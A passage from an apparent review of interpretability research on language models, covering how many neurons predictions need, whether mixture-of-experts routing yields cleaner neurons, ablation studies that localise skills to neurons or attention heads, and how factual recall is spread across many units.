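| Family | Smallest and largest model | Neurons needed per token | Increase |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 | 270M and 27B | 14,000 and 286,000 | 20.5 times |
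| Qwen3 | 0.6B and 14B | 31,000 and 187,000 | 6.1 times |
| OLMo | 1B and 7B | 45,000 and 105,000 | 2.3 times |
| Granite | 2B and 8B | 121,000 and 170,000 | 1.4 times |

Judging only by the smallest and largest Gemma 3 models, doubling a model's neurons multiplies the number needed for one prediction by about 1.8. Some of the increase comes from depth, since the smallest model has 18 layers and the largest has 62. But the number needed per layer also rises about sixfold, from roughly 780 to 4,600.

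Szatkowski, Będkowski and colleagues (2025), in *Universal Properties of Activation Sparsity in Modern Large Language Models*, found the same trend in the share with a different method. For each token, they kept only the largest activations in a layer, just enough to add up to a chosen fraction of the layer's total. A token with a few dominant neurons therefore kept fewer than a token with many moderate ones. They then measured the largest proportion of activations that a model could lose while retaining 99 per cent of its accuracy on a set of standard tests. This proportion tended to grow with model size in the Gemma 3, Llama and Qwen2.5 families.

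The counts in the table are upper limits on how many neurons the models need, because activation strength is only a rough guide to a neuron's effect and setting activations to zero can be damaging. Choosing neurons by their effect and setting the others to their average activations might preserve the same loss with far fewer neurons.

The fixed budget may also exaggerate the growth. Larger models usually have a lower loss, so 2.9 per cent of it is a smaller absolute amount, 0.058 nats for a loss of 2 compared with 0.087 for a loss of 3. The test also compares each model with its own full performance, so larger models have more to preserve. A 27-billion-parameter model might need far fewer neurons to match the smallest model in its family.

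### Why the share and the number lead to different conclusions

The estimates in this section differ by a factor of more than a thousand, but they do not contradict each other:

| Test | What has to survive | Removed neurons become | Neurons kept |
|---|---|---|---|
| Arora and colleagues, agreement | The choice between two verb forms | Their average | About 200 in the whole sentence |
| Tigges and colleagues, ordinary text | The average loss, to within 2.9 per cent | Zero | 320 per layer on each token, plus the shared expert |
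| inneratom-ai, largest Gemma 3 model | The average loss, to within 2.9 per cent | Zero | About 286,000 on each token |

A neuron that helps a model choose "have" over "owned" affects the loss but not the choice between "have" and "has". The loss also depends on neurons that prepare information for later tokens. So a researcher may need only a few hundred neurons to explain one such choice, but hundreds of thousands to explain everything the model predicts.

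The share is the more useful figure for saving computation. A program that could skip 80 per cent of the neurons would avoid most of an MLP's arithmetic. However, Szatkowski and colleagues point out that it would first have to predict which neurons will be weak, because calculating their activations takes most of the computation.

The share also indicates how selective neurons are. If a model needs 21.5 per cent of its neurons on the average token, the average neuron is needed on 21.5 per cent of tokens. That is far too often for a neuron that responds only to the Titanic, and it is hard to reconcile with typical neurons being both narrow specialists and necessary whenever the rule keeps them. However, the average could combine some neurons that matter on almost every token with many that rarely matter, or the rule could be keeping neurons that do little.

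For a person trying to read the model, the number of neurons matters more than the percentage. Reading 286,000 descriptions at ten seconds each would take 33 days without a break. A model ten times larger that needed half the percentage of its neurons would take five times as long to read, even though it would look cleaner on a graph of percentages.

The number of neurons also shows how crowded the residual stream is. One prediction needs about 22 neurons per channel in the smallest Gemma 3 model, which has 640 channels, and about 53 per channel in the largest, which has 5,376. But many of these neurons may contribute to the same features, so the number does not prove superposition in the residual stream. Neither the share nor the number of neurons can establish whether features overlap within the MLP, because the number would also be large if a thousand neurons each represented one town.

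### What an average loss can hide

A small rise in average loss can hide serious damage to a rare skill. If pruning adds 10 nats to the loss on one token in a thousand, which is enough to destroy the skill used there, the average rises by only 0.01 nats. A model with a starting loss of 2 nats could lose five such skills and its average loss would rise by 2.5 per cent, still within the 2.9 per cent allowed.

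Szatkowski and colleagues found that tolerance for pruning varies substantially between tasks. Models could generally lose more activations on tests where their accuracy was high before pruning, so an average over all the tests overstates how much pruning the harder ones can take. Pruning can also increase the loss without reducing accuracy. On a multiple-choice question, for example, the model's confidence in the right answer can fall from 90 to 40 per cent without changing its score, provided no other answer overtakes it.

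Reasoning is especially vulnerable to pruning, because one mistake can ruin everything that follows. If pruning causes a fatal error on one token in a thousand, a 1,000-token solution has only a 37 per cent chance of avoiding one. Tigges and colleagues treat reasoning separately and describe restoring it with "double-negative activations", which presumably means that both factors in a gated neuron are negative. Since Swish never falls below −0.28, such activations are usually small, and a rule that keeps only the strongest activations would discard most of them. If reasoning depends on them, activation strength is a poor guide to which neurons it needs.

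A better test would set a separate budget for each skill and report the worst result alongside the average. Researchers could also use ordinary text to choose which neurons to keep, then measure the damage on tasks such as long proofs or rare languages. The number of neurons needed would probably rise, because slightly better predictions of common words could no longer make up for the loss of a rare ability.

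## Does routing tokens to experts make neurons cleaner, as the toy models predict?

The model that Tigges and colleagues pruned is a mixture of experts (MoE). If routing itself makes neurons cleaner, results from such models may not carry over to dense ones. *Toy Models of Superposition* predicted in 2022 that MoEs would have less superposition.

### Why experts should need less sharing

Superposition helps a network that has too few neurons, but Elhage and colleagues pointed out that the real constraint is computation. In a dense layer, adding neurons adds computation, because the layer computes every neuron for every token. A neuron for German words takes as much computation on French text as on German. Packing several rare features into one neuron avoids this waste.

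An MoE avoids this by skipping most of its neurons for each token and running only the experts that the router scores highest. The table compares one layer of OLMo-1B, a dense model, with one layer of OLMoE-1B-7B, an MoE from the same lab. Each gated neuron has three weight vectors, so it needs three multiplications per channel of the residual stream.

| | OLMo-1B | OLMoE-1B-7B |
|---|---|---|
| Neurons in the layer | 8,192 | 65,536 (64 experts of 1,024) |
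| Neurons computed per token | 8,192 | 8,192 (8 experts) |
| Multiplications per channel, including the router | 24,576 | 24,640 |

The MoE layer has eight times as many neurons as the dense layer and uses 0.3 per cent more computation. Eight neurons in different experts, each serving one feature, could replace a dense neuron that serves eight unrelated features. Elhage and colleagues argue that superposition exploits a gap between the sparsity of neurons and the sparsity of features, and that MoE uses up the same gap.

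Routing can make a feature more common among an expert's tokens, but not always common enough for the toy models to give it its own neuron. An OLMoE expert receives an eighth of all tokens on average. If it receives every token that has a certain feature, the feature is eight times as common there as in ordinary text. But a feature found on one token in a million is still on only one in 125,000 of the expert's tokens, which is rare enough for the toy models to favour sharing neurons. Routing also switches neurons on in whole blocks, so it helps only if the router can recognise groups of features that belong together.

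### Experts in toy networks

In *Sparsity and Superposition in Mixture of Experts*, Chaudhari, Nuer and Thorstenson (2025) added experts and a router to the ReLU output model. They gave each network 100 equally important features and 20 dimensions, with the dimensions either in one dense layer or divided among 4, 10 or 20 experts. The dense network represented more features than it had dimensions. The MoEs stayed close to one feature per dimension, and superposition decreased as the number of experts grew. The dense network had the lowest loss at every level of feature sparsity, but MoEs with more experts came closer to matching its loss.

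Elhage and colleagues described a trade in which an MoE gets extra neurons for the same computation, but the MoEs in these experiments had no more dimensions than the dense network and used only a fifth or a quarter of their dimensions on each input. When Chaudhari and colleagues instead made each expert as large as the dense network, the sharp boundaries between ignored, shared and dedicated features disappeared, and features generally overlapped less.

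The smallest example shows how a router can replace the sharing of dimensions between features. Three experts, each with one dimension, had to handle two features. The best network used one expert when only the first feature was present, another when only the second was, and the third when both were. Its loss was 0.025, compared with 0.08 for a network that sent every input to the same expert.

Like the ReLU output model, these networks have no privileged basis in their hidden layers. The experiments support the prediction about superposition, but they can't show whether individual neurons become cleaner.

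### Probing the neurons of real experts

Herbst, Wermter and Lee (2026), in *The Expert Strikes Back*, compared six dense language models with six MoEs, mostly pairing models that use similar numbers of parameters per token. They trained k-sparse probes on 1 to 64 neurons to detect 58 concepts, including parts of speech, types of program code and elements of LaTeX, a typesetting language. For each concept, they took the best F1 score from any layer of a dense model or any expert of an MoE.

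Expert neurons did better in all four categories of concept, and the gap was widest for single neurons. The plotted averages mostly lie between 0.8 and 1, so the gap is at most about 0.2. OLMoE also beat OLMo-7B, a dense model with about as many total parameters. MoEs scored higher when a smaller share of their experts was active. Mixtral-8x7B, which uses a quarter of its experts on each token, scored noticeably lower than Qwen3-30B-A3B, which uses about 6 per cent. This second effect is smaller, since the averages for MoEs at different levels of routing sparsity all lie between about 0.9 and 1.

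The dense probes used all 5,000 tokens for a concept, but each expert's probe used only the tokens that the router sent to that expert. Herbst and colleagues chose this design to study what an expert does in practice. But the router has already done part of the sorting by then, and it can also unbalance the sample, which starts with equal numbers of tokens with and without the concept. If 95 per cent of the tokens sent to an expert are LaTeX, a probe that always predicts "LaTeX" has an F1 score of 0.97 without using any neuron. On a balanced sample it would score 0.67. Unless the researchers rebalanced each expert's tokens, some of the high scores may be due to the router rather than the expert's neurons.

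Taking the best expert also favours models with many experts. Qwen3-30B-A3B has 6,144, and each would receive on average about 312 of the 5,000 tokens, with 78 of those in the test set. If every expert's probe were right 90 per cent of the time, with independent errors, the chance that at least one got all 78 test tokens right would be about 80 per cent. With the same underlying accuracy, the best of 36 dense layers, tested on 1,250 tokens each, would typically reach only 92 per cent. If the same test tokens are used to choose the best expert and to measure its accuracy, the model with more experts will tend to score higher even when its neurons are no better.

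Both problems get worse as routing becomes sparser, because each expert receives fewer tokens and there are usually more experts to choose from. Mixtral has only 256 experts in total. The rise in scores with sparser routing is therefore weak evidence that routing changed the neurons.

The comparison with OLMo-7B doesn't remove these problems. It controls for the number of parameters but not the number of neurons, which is about 1.05 million in OLMoE and about 352,000 in OLMo-7B. The 2022 argument relies on extra neurons, so the comparison is consistent with the prediction, but it doesn't establish whether routing adds anything else.

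### A stable core during training

In *Deconstructing Pre-training*, Wang, Li and colleagues (2026) followed OLMoE and OLMo-7B through training. They gave the models prompts based on 906 pairs, such as a country and its capital, and scored each neuron by how much its output raised the log-probability of the right answer.

In the MoE, the set of the most important 1 per cent of MLP neurons became increasingly stable. By the end of training, the sets from consecutive checkpoints overlapped by 44 per cent (the neurons in both sets as a share of those in either), compared with 5 per cent in the dense model. Learning was also more concentrated in the MoE, where the 1 per cent of neurons that gained the most importance at each step accounted for 49 per cent of all gains, compared with 26 per cent in the dense model.

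Removing the top 1 per cent of neurons nevertheless damaged the MoE less than the dense model. The rate at which the right answer was among the model's ten most likely tokens fell by 35 per cent in the MoE and by 96 per cent in the dense model. Wang and colleagues conclude that the MoE has a stable core but distributes its knowledge more widely.

One per cent of the neurons is about 10,500 in OLMoE and 3,500 in OLMo-7B. But OLMoE uses only an eighth of its neurons on each token. If the removed neurons were spread evenly over its experts, about 1,300 of them would have been used on each token, fewer than the 3,500 in OLMo-7B. The true number may be higher, since important neurons are probably more common in the experts that these prompts use.

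The two models also differed in attention, where there are no experts. Removing the ten most important attention heads (the units that move information between tokens) reduced the score by 9 per cent in the MoE and 50 per cent in the dense model, although ten heads are 4 per cent of OLMoE's heads and only 1 per cent of OLMo-7B's. Routing could affect attention indirectly, but the models also differ in depth and training. OLMoE was trained on 5 trillion tokens, twice as many as OLMo-7B, with more code and mathematics. Wang and colleagues acknowledge that the difference in training text could affect the results. With one model of each kind, they can't attribute the difference to routing alone.

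Their finding is compatible with that of Herbst and colleagues, because a model can distribute its knowledge over many neurons while each neuron responds to only one thing. For example, knowledge of a thousand towns could be spread over a thousand neurons, with each neuron responding to one town.

### Grouping the tokens without the router

inneratom-ai tested directly whether the router's sorting makes neurons look clean. It called a neuron selective if its strongest activations fall on few distinct tokens. Expert neurons looked unusually selective, but only on the tokens that the router sends them. In two MoEs, inneratom-ai then grouped the same tokens with k-means, a standard algorithm that puts similar vectors into the same group. The neurons looked almost as selective as they had with the router's groups.

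A neuron might respond equally to "return" in program code and "Tuesday" in news reports. Across all text, its strongest activations are split between the two words. If a router sends it only code, its strongest activations are all on "return". The same neuron in a dense model would look just as selective if some other method separated the code from the news before the measurement. High selectivity on sorted tokens is therefore not evidence that training with a router produced a different kind of neuron.

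An expert that never receives news never activates on "Tuesday", so the selectivity is still real for someone interpreting an MoE. In a dense model, the neuron responds to both words and affects the output however a researcher groups the tokens. Routing can therefore make a model easier to interpret without changing what its neurons would respond to if they received every token.

The k-means result also has limits. Most routers are linear, so a good match between the two groupings is partly expected. Wang, Hayou and Nalisnick (2026), in *The Myth of Expert Specialization in MoEs*, show that a linear router must give tokens with similar hidden states (its input vectors) similar scores for each expert. But similar scores don't require similar hidden states, so one expert can also receive very different tokens.

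K-means may also produce selectivity too easily. Ye, Yuan and Sharkey (*Polysemantic Experts, Monosemantic Paths*, 2026) applied it to nine layers of gpt-oss-20b, an open MoE from OpenAI, and grouped tokens that shared a cluster in every layer. Ten tokens sampled from such a group included only 1.4 distinct ones on average, compared with 4.3 when they used only the part of the hidden state that the router can read. In a group of mostly one repeated token, almost any neuron looks selective, and so does a random direction. Groups from a single layer are less narrow, but a random direction would still be a useful control for the check by inneratom-ai.

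inneratom-ai has not yet repeated the check on Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, the model that Tigges and colleagues studied. The choice of expert there depends much less on which token it is, so the result from the other two models may not apply.

### Separating training from sorting

To separate the two effects, researchers could train a dense model and an MoE on the same text with the same computation per token. They would record which tokens the router sends to each expert, then measure the dense model's neurons on those same groups. The table shows made-up results. Selectivity is the share of a neuron's strongest activations that fall on its most common token.

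| Neurons | Tokens used for the measurement | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|
| Dense | All | 30% |
| Dense | Random groups, as large as the router's | 32% |
| Dense | The router's groups | 60% |
| Expert | The router's groups | 65% |

In this case, smaller samples account for 2 of the 35 percentage points between the first row and the last, and sorting accounts for 28. Only the remaining 5 could come from training with experts. If the dense neurons had stayed at 32 per cent on the router's groups, almost all of the difference would come from training. A fair comparison of the best probes would also need the same number of neurons to choose from and equally balanced samples.

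Forcing every token through every expert is less informative, though it seems simpler. It produces activations that never occur in normal use, so training put no pressure on them to be clean. A better addition would be an MoE whose router assigns tokens at random throughout training. It would have just as many extra neurons, but every expert would process every kind of feature, so by the 2022 argument sharing should fall little, if at all.

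### Unrelated topics in one expert

An expert may have several jobs even if routing gives its neurons fewer. Herbst and colleagues had a language model describe each expert from the texts where it contributed most to the residual stream. A second model then used the descriptions to recognise each expert's texts, and most descriptions scored above 0.8. One expert specialised in closing LaTeX brackets.

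Lasy, Cai and Ayonrinde (2026), in *RouterInterp*, found that experts covered a wider mix of topics than Herbst and colleagues had reported. For each expert, they took the 20 SAE entries that best predicted when the router would choose it, and sorted the entries' descriptions into about 50 topics. An average expert's entries covered about 11 topics in both OLMoE and gpt-oss-20b, compared with 1 if each expert had a single subject and about 17 if entries were assigned at random. The two studies may differ because Herbst and colleagues used only the strongest contributions, which can hide an expert's other uses, just as looking only at a neuron's top texts can hide what else it responds to.

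Lasy and colleagues suggest that experts combine unrelated topics because those topics rarely occur together, which is also why toy neurons combine unrelated features. Small training batches may add to this mixing. Training usually rewards routers for using all experts about equally, and when a batch covers few topics, the router can do this only by spreading each topic over many experts.

A token's route through the experts in several layers can be specific even when the individual experts are not. Ye and colleagues followed the top-scoring expert in each of nine layers of gpt-oss-20b and found that tokens with the same route usually had related meanings, even in different languages. For example, "cholesterol", "sugar" and "grasa" (Spanish for "fat") shared a route. With 32 experts per layer, there are about 35 trillion possible routes through those nine layers.

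## Which capabilities depend on a small set of units?

A skill such as arithmetic could depend mainly on a small part of a dense model, even though the model is not already divided into blocks as a mixture of experts is. To test this, researchers ablate a few units and compare the damage to one task with the damage to others.

### Ablating one task's neurons and testing another

In 2022, *Finding Skill Neurons in Pre-trained Transformer-based Language Models* reported that similar tasks tend to depend on similar neurons. In *Modular Cognitive Architecture Emerges in Large Language Models*, Han, Andreas and colleagues (2026) tested this on six models of 24 to 123 billion parameters, using 46 tasks. They sorted the tasks into four domains that rely on different networks in the human brain. Eight tasks tested language, such as subject-verb agreement, and 20 tested formal reasoning (arithmetic,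 logic and computer code). Nine tested physical reasoning, such as whether an object floats, and nine tested social reasoning, such as how someone feels after losing a competition.

Every item had two versions with different correct answers, such as "132 − 129 =" and "130 − 129 =". The researchers scored each neuron by gradient-based attribution, using its activation on the other version as the replacement value. For each task they kept the top 0.1 per cent of neurons, between 1,311 and 2,523 depending on the model. They scored neurons only at the last token of the prompt, so the method misses any neuron that affects the answer only at earlier tokens.

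The sets of top neurons for two tasks overlapped by an average of 12.9 per cent within a domain and 3.0 per cent across domains. Overlap here is the number of neurons in both sets divided by the number in at least one. If two sets are the same size, a 12.9 per cent overlap means they share about 23 per cent of their neurons, so even tasks in the same domain had mostly different top neurons.

Han and colleagues then ablated each task's neurons while the model did each of the other 45 tasks, which gave 2,070 pairs. They ablated a neuron by replacing its activation with its value on the other version of the item being tested. Accuracy fell by an average of 25.9 percentage points when both tasks came from the same domain and by 2.5 points when they did not.

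| Domain of the ablated neurons | Drop on other tasks in the domain | Drop on tasks in other domains | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Formal reasoning | 32.0 points | 3.0 points | 10.6 |
| Language | 20.4 points | 0.46 points | 44.3 |
| Physical reasoning | 16.0 points | 4.1 points | 3.9 |
| Social reasoning | 7.9 points | 2.0 points | 4.0 |

Formal reasoning looks the most localised and social reasoning the most distributed when measured by the drop within the domain, but language looks by far the most localised when measured by the ratio. The result for social reasoning was not statistically significant.

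Han and colleagues left out the cases in which a task loses its own neurons, so the drops in the first column, and therefore the ranking, reflect how much the tasks in a domain depend on each other's neurons. If judging emotions and judging beliefs each depended on a different small set of neurons, social reasoning would look distributed in this table even though each task was localised.

The effect of replacing a neuron's activation also depends on the replacement value. A neuron that tracks whether a noun is singular has almost the same activation for "132 − 129 =" and "130 − 129 =". Swapping one value for the other changes little, even if the model relies on that neuron to read the question. The method could therefore partly explain why language neurons have such a tiny effect on other domains. Han and colleagues checked this in one model, Qwen2.5-32B, by also setting neurons to zero or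 to their average activation.

| Domain | Swapped | Average | Zero |
|---|---|---|---|
| Formal reasoning | 32.9 | 8.0 | 6.2 |
| Language | 19.6 | 6.2 | 8.5 |
| Physical reasoning | 14.9 | 1.8 | 3.7 |
| Social reasoning | 5.6 | 1.9 | 1.5 |

These are drops in points on other tasks in the same domain. Zeroing language neurons lowered accuracy in other domains by only 0.7 points, so they are selective. But most of the damage within domains disappeared. A swapped activation pushes the model towards the other version's answer, while a zero or an average mostly removes information. Formal reasoning and language rank in the top two with all three methods, but their order changes. Physical and social reasoning are almost tied when neurons are set to their averages.

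The neurons do not form sharply separated modules. When the researchers swapped the top 5 per cent of neurons in the same model instead of the top 0.1 per cent, the average drop within a domain rose from 18.3 to 43.0 points. The drop in other domains rose proportionally more, from 2.0 to 16.6 points.

### Five attention heads

Bair, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Compressed Sensing for Capability Localization in Large Language Models*, looked for skills in attention heads. Llama 3.1 8B has 1,024 heads, and testing them one by one takes 1,024 evaluations. The researchers found the important ones for mathematics with 100. In each evaluation they zeroed a different 2 per cent of the heads, so that each head was off about twice in total. They then fitted

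accuracy ≈ β₀ + the sum of xⱼ over the zeroed heads,

where β₀ is the accuracy of the intact model and xⱼ is the change caused by losing head j. An L1 penalty set most of the xⱼ to zero. The method assumes that only a few heads matter for a task and that their effects roughly add up.

The table shows how many points each model lost when the researchers zeroed the five heads that mattered most for a skill. The score for swearing is the number of swear words the model produces when asked for them.

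| Model | Maths problems | Programming | Swearing | Rhyming |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 1B | 22.8 | 6.9 | 73.0 | 32.7 |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 40.8 | 10.4 | 36.0 | 20.1 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 40.6 | 11.7 | 80.0 | 18.3 |
| Qwen 2.5 3B | 31.7 | 49.0 | 21.8 | 17.4 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 60.5 | 34.9 | 61.2 | 27.7 |
| Qwen 2.5 14B | 23.3 | 36.0 | 32.6 | 30.1 |

The average score on four general tests never fell by more than 3.7 points. Zeroing five random heads in Llama 3.1 8B lowered the score on the maths problems by only about 6 points. Setting the five maths heads to their averages lowered it by 36.3 points, almost as much as zeroing them, so this result depends much less on the replacement value than the results for neurons do. Disabling the heads chosen with word problems also reduced accuracy on plain arithmetic, a different test of the same skill, by 60 points.

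Bair and colleagues conclude that larger models localise skills more strongly, but their figures give this only weak support. The drop grows with each step in size in only two of the eight combinations of model family and skill, programming in Llama and rhyming in Qwen. For maths, the largest Qwen model lost the least. Five heads are a smaller share of a larger model (Qwen 2.5 3B has 576 heads and the 14B model has 1,920), which counts in favour of the claim. But the drop also depends on how well the model could already do the task, and some results varied greatly between runs. The figure of 32.6 for swearing in the 14B model has a standard deviation of 30.2.

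### Heads that make a task worse

Removing heads can also improve performance. Nguyen, Bair and Kolter (2026), in *Can Capability Enhancement Be Localized?*, zeroed each head in turn in three models of about 3 billion parameters and kept the ten whose removal helped a task most. They tried all 175 combinations of up to three of these heads, chose the best, and tested it on new questions. Accuracy rose in all 12 reported pairings of model and task, by 1.3 to 13.1 points. The largest gain was in arithmetic, where SmolLM3 improved from 70.4 to 83.5 per cent.

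To show how successful training could produce such a head, Nguyen and colleagues analysed a small attention model with three heads and two equally common tasks. One input feature appears in both tasks, and the model should ignore it in task A but multiply it by a in task B. The model cannot tell from this feature which task it is doing, so the best compromise is to multiply by a/2, which gives each task a squared error of a²/4. Nguyen and colleagues proved that training from small random weights concentrates each feature in one head, chosen at random. Each task also has one useful feature of its own, and the chance that both of these are in different heads from the shared feature is (2/3)², or 4/9. In that case, removing the shared feature's head reduces the error on task A to zero and raises the error on task B to a².

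Nguyen and colleagues acknowledge that this may not happen in the language models, but it shows that an ablation score is a net effect. A head that helps with half the questions in a test and interferes with the other half could score zero, even though the model uses it on every question.

### Repetition loops in Gemma 4

Google's Gemma 4 models sometimes get stuck in repetition loops when they list many facts. Asked for the 88 constellations, for example, the smallest model, E2B, gave mostly correct answers up to number 47 and then wrote "Volans" for each of the rest. *When Can One Neuron Fix Repetition Loops in LLMs?* (Lazaridis, Sharma and colleagues, 2026) describes attempts to stop these loops by editing a few neurons or experts.

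In E2B, reversing the sign of one neuron's output eliminated all 13 loops in the 128 outputs that the researchers used to choose the edit. The edit was much less effective on new prompts and random seeds, where it stopped five loops but started three others.

| Model | Edit | Loops in 96 new outputs, before and after |
|---|---|---|
| E2B | 1 neuron reversed | 6 and 4 |
| E2B | 1 neuron reversed, 1 amplified | 6 and 1 |
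| E4B | 3 neurons zeroed | 18 and 2 |
| 31B | 1,062 neurons zeroed | 13 and 3 |
| 26B, a mixture of experts | 3 experts zeroed | 9 and 6 |

The researchers compared the edits in the last four rows with random edits of the same size in the same layers. The chosen edits clearly did better in E4B and, in one of two modes, in E2B and 31B. In the 26B model they did no better than random ones. The two-neuron edit also reduced the share of correct items that E2B's lists covered from 80 to 70 per cent.

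The table lists the smallest successful edits that an exploratory search found, so it does not establish that loops depend on one neuron in a small model and a thousand in a large one. For 31B, the researchers combined 1,000 neurons chosen with one prompt and 100 chosen with another. Neuron rankings were also unstable. When the researchers recomputed them from other loops on the same prompt, the top 100 neurons overlapped by only about 10 per cent in E4B and 20 per cent in 31B.

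Editing a single neuron can stop a loop even if the loop does not depend on that neuron. Zeroing the three neurons that contributed most to E2B's loops left 4 of the original 13 loops, apparently because other neurons could sustain them. Reversing a neuron makes it counteract the loop, which can work even if many other neurons promote the loop. Edits also did not work best in the layers that contributed most to the repeated word.

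### Necessary but not sufficient

If damaging a unit hurts one task more than others, the model needs that unit, or at least its usual activation, more for that task. This does not show that the unit can do the task by itself. When Bair and colleagues kept the task-specific heads and zeroed most of the others, the models performed poorly.

A small set of units can also be a bottleneck for a computation that happens elsewhere. Two attention heads account for most of the damage to maths in Llama 3.1 8B, where removing both lowers the score by 35 points. Earlier research had found that in a sum, one of them attends to the first number and the other to the second. If the heads pass these numbers to the neurons that add them, removing the heads would ruin arithmetic no matter how many neurons do the adding.

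A bottleneck can be mistaken for a task-specific head. Zeroing one head in the second layer of the same model lowers scores by 81 points on maths, 63 on programming and 38 on the general tests. The edited model may repeat one sentence of its reasoning, or answer every programming question with a function that checks for prime numbers. Bair and colleagues call such heads universal and exclude them from the task-specific sets. If they had tested only maths, this head would have looked like the most important maths head in the model.

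Pruning is a more demanding test, because the remaining units have to do the task. In *On the creation of narrow AI*, Michaud, Parker-Sartori and Tegmark (2025) removed neurons from Llama 3.2 1B and then trained it further on Python code. After a moderate amount of training, removing the neurons with the lowest attribution scores on Python worked no better than removing random ones. They found no clear division between Python neurons and the rest.

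The retraining may have rebuilt the skill in the remaining neurons, so this result does not rule out specialised neurons in the original model. Predicting Python files is also a much broader task than predicting the output of one short function, since the files contain comments, names and ordinary English text. In small networks trained on two unrelated puzzles, Michaud and colleagues pruned as much as they could without losing the ability to solve the first puzzle, and could often still recover some ability at the second. How entangled the two abilities were depended heavily on the network's random initialisation.

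### Backups

A small drop in performance can also be misleading, because other units may compensate for the ones removed. Given "Mary and John went to the store; John gave a drink to", GPT-2 small should continue with "Mary". Three attention heads do much of the copying of the name, and the model's score for "Mary" is normally 2.57 higher than its score for "John". Removing all three heads changes this margin by only 0.28, because eight backup heads take over. In *Conditional Co-Ablation*, Gong, Lu and colleagues (2026) found that removing the main heads and the backups together does 1.9 times as much damage as the sum of their individual effects.

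Backups are hard to find because they may do almost nothing in the intact model. Gong and colleagues therefore measured each head's effect twice and ranked heads by

growth = effect of removing the head once the main heads are gone − effect of removing it from the intact model.

Ranking heads after removing the main three placed a known backup above a random other head 94 per cent of the time, compared with 67 per cent for the best method that used only the intact model. As a control, other sets of three heads were removed that did about as much damage as the main three. The ranking then no longer picked out the backups, so the backups respond to the loss of particular heads and not to damage in general.

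*Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models* (2024) reports that models of various families and sizes compensate in this way for lost heads, though imperfectly. The small drops for social and physical reasoning could therefore mean that those tasks use many neurons, that other neurons compensate well for the lost ones, or that related tasks share few neurons. One could distinguish these cases by ablating a task's own neurons, recomputing the scores in the damaged model, and ablating again.

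### Format or skill?

Sometimes a unit handles a question's format rather than its content. In the two smaller Llama models, Bair and colleagues found that removing a single head reduced accuracy on WMDP, a test of hazardous knowledge, almost to the 25 per cent expected from guessing. But accuracy fell just as far on MMLU, a test of general knowledge in the same multiple-choice format, and hardly changed on three other general tests. Testing on WMDP alone could have suggested that the head stored dangerous knowledge. The researchers found no such head in Llama 3.1 8B.

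Format could also affect the comparison of the four domains. Seven of the nine physical tasks use the same template, with two worked examples followed by a new case, and three of the nine social tasks use a similar one. Neurons that continue this pattern could rank highly in all ten of these tasks, which might help explain why ablating physical-reasoning neurons did the most damage outside their own domain.

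Han and colleagues ran two checks on whether the prompts alone produced the pattern. The first used GPT-2 small, which can do the language tasks but not the reasoning ones. If the prompts were enough, GPT-2 small should have shown the whole pattern, but it showed a separation only between language and everything else, not between the kinds of reasoning. The second check grouped the tasks by the similarity of their prompts. On a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is a perfect match with the four domains, the best of these groupings scored 0.39, compared with 0.78 for groups based on neurons.

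Prompt similarity still explains part of the result. After the researchers adjusted for it, tasks in the same domain still shared more neurons than other tasks did. But when they used the similarity measure that best captures the meaning of whole sentences, the remaining effect was about a third as large as with the other three measures. A stronger test would put the same physical questions into several formats and also use the shared template for unrelated questions.

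### What predicts the ranking?

The toy models suggest that common and important features are the most likely to get their own neurons, so frequent tasks might be more localised. Language fits this, because grammar matters in almost every sentence, but social reasoning does not. Text about people is surely more common than sums with three-digit numbers, yet in the main comparison social reasoning is the least localised and formal reasoning the most. Nobody has measured importance, meaning how much a model's overall loss would rise if it lost each skill.

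The number of distinct features a task involves fits the order better. Subject-verb agreement depends mostly on whether the subject is singular or plural, and sums reuse the same ten digits, whereas working out how people feel can involve competitions, parties, public praise and much else. *Neuron Empirical Gradient* (2024) hints at the same pattern. Its probes reached their best accuracy on most language tasks with at most 256 neurons, but used more on tasks that require factual knowledge. However, nine of the 20 formal tasks are variations on arithmetic, and tasks this similar would share neurons however many features they involve.

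Four domains are too few to establish which factor explains localisation. They can come in 24 different orders, so a factor unrelated to localisation would match the observed order one time in 24. With three such factors, the chance of at least one perfect match is about 12 per cent. In the results for attention heads, programming had the smallest drop of the four skills in all three Llama models but the largest in two of the three Qwen models. The nature of the task therefore cannot be the only influence, though the two families may have seen very different amounts of code in training.

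Huang, Wurgaft and colleagues (2026), in *Why Larger Models Learn More*, offer a way to separate frequency from the number of features. They proved that a simple linear network trained on several tasks keeps the features with the highest utility,

utility = frequency of the task × weight of the feature within it.

Suppose one task makes up 10 per cent of the data and another 1 per cent, and each task's features have weights of 1, 1/4, 1/9 and so on. Multiplying each weight by the task's share of the data gives the common task's first three features utilities of 0.1, 0.025 and 0.011, while the rare task's best feature has 0.01. A network with room for three features would learn nothing about the rare task. The researchers also trained language models with up to 4 billion parameters on ordinary text mixed with invented tasks, and only the larger models learned the tasks that were both rare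 and complex.

These experiments show which features a model learns but don't measure how many neurons it uses for each. Because the researchers set the frequency and complexity of the invented tasks, they could use the same design to measure this too. After training, they would ablate each task's own neurons in order of importance and count how many it takes to halve the model's accuracy. If frequency determines localisation, the count should change when a task becomes more common but no more complex; if the number of features does, the count should rise with complexity even when frequency stays the same.

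## Why does recalling a fact involve many neurons?

Research since 2021 has found that models usually assemble a factual answer from many small contributions. A single neuron could complete "The Colosseum is in the country of" by responding to the Colosseum and adding "Italy", and in 2021 researchers thought they had found neurons of roughly this kind. Researchers now disagree about whether people can understand the many small contributions one at a time.

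### One fact on its way through a model

Geva, Bastings and colleagues (2023), in *Dissecting Recall of Factual Associations in Auto-Regressive Language Models*, traced recall through three steps. At the last token of the subject's name, early MLP blocks add many of the subject's attributes to the residual stream, whether or not they are relevant to the question. For the Colosseum, these might include Rome, Italy and gladiators. Attention then carries information about the relation (here, "in the country of") to the end of the prompt. Attention heads there extract from the subject's vector the attribute that fits the relation. Some of these heads hold links between subjects and attributes in their own weights, so part of the fact can be stored outside the neurons.

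The last step of recalling a fact usually involves more than one attention head. In *Summing Up the Facts* (2024), Chughtai, Cooney and Nanda found several mechanisms that each raise the right answer's score but are often too weak to produce that answer alone. Some heads extract attributes of the subject regardless of the question, while others promote answers of the right type regardless of the subject.

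| Source of the contribution | Italy | Rome | France |
|---|---|---|---|
| Heads that respond to the subject | 2 | 2 | 0 |
| Heads that respond to the relation | 1.5 | 0 | 1.5 |
| MLP neurons that promote countries | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Total | 4.5 | 2 | 2.5 |

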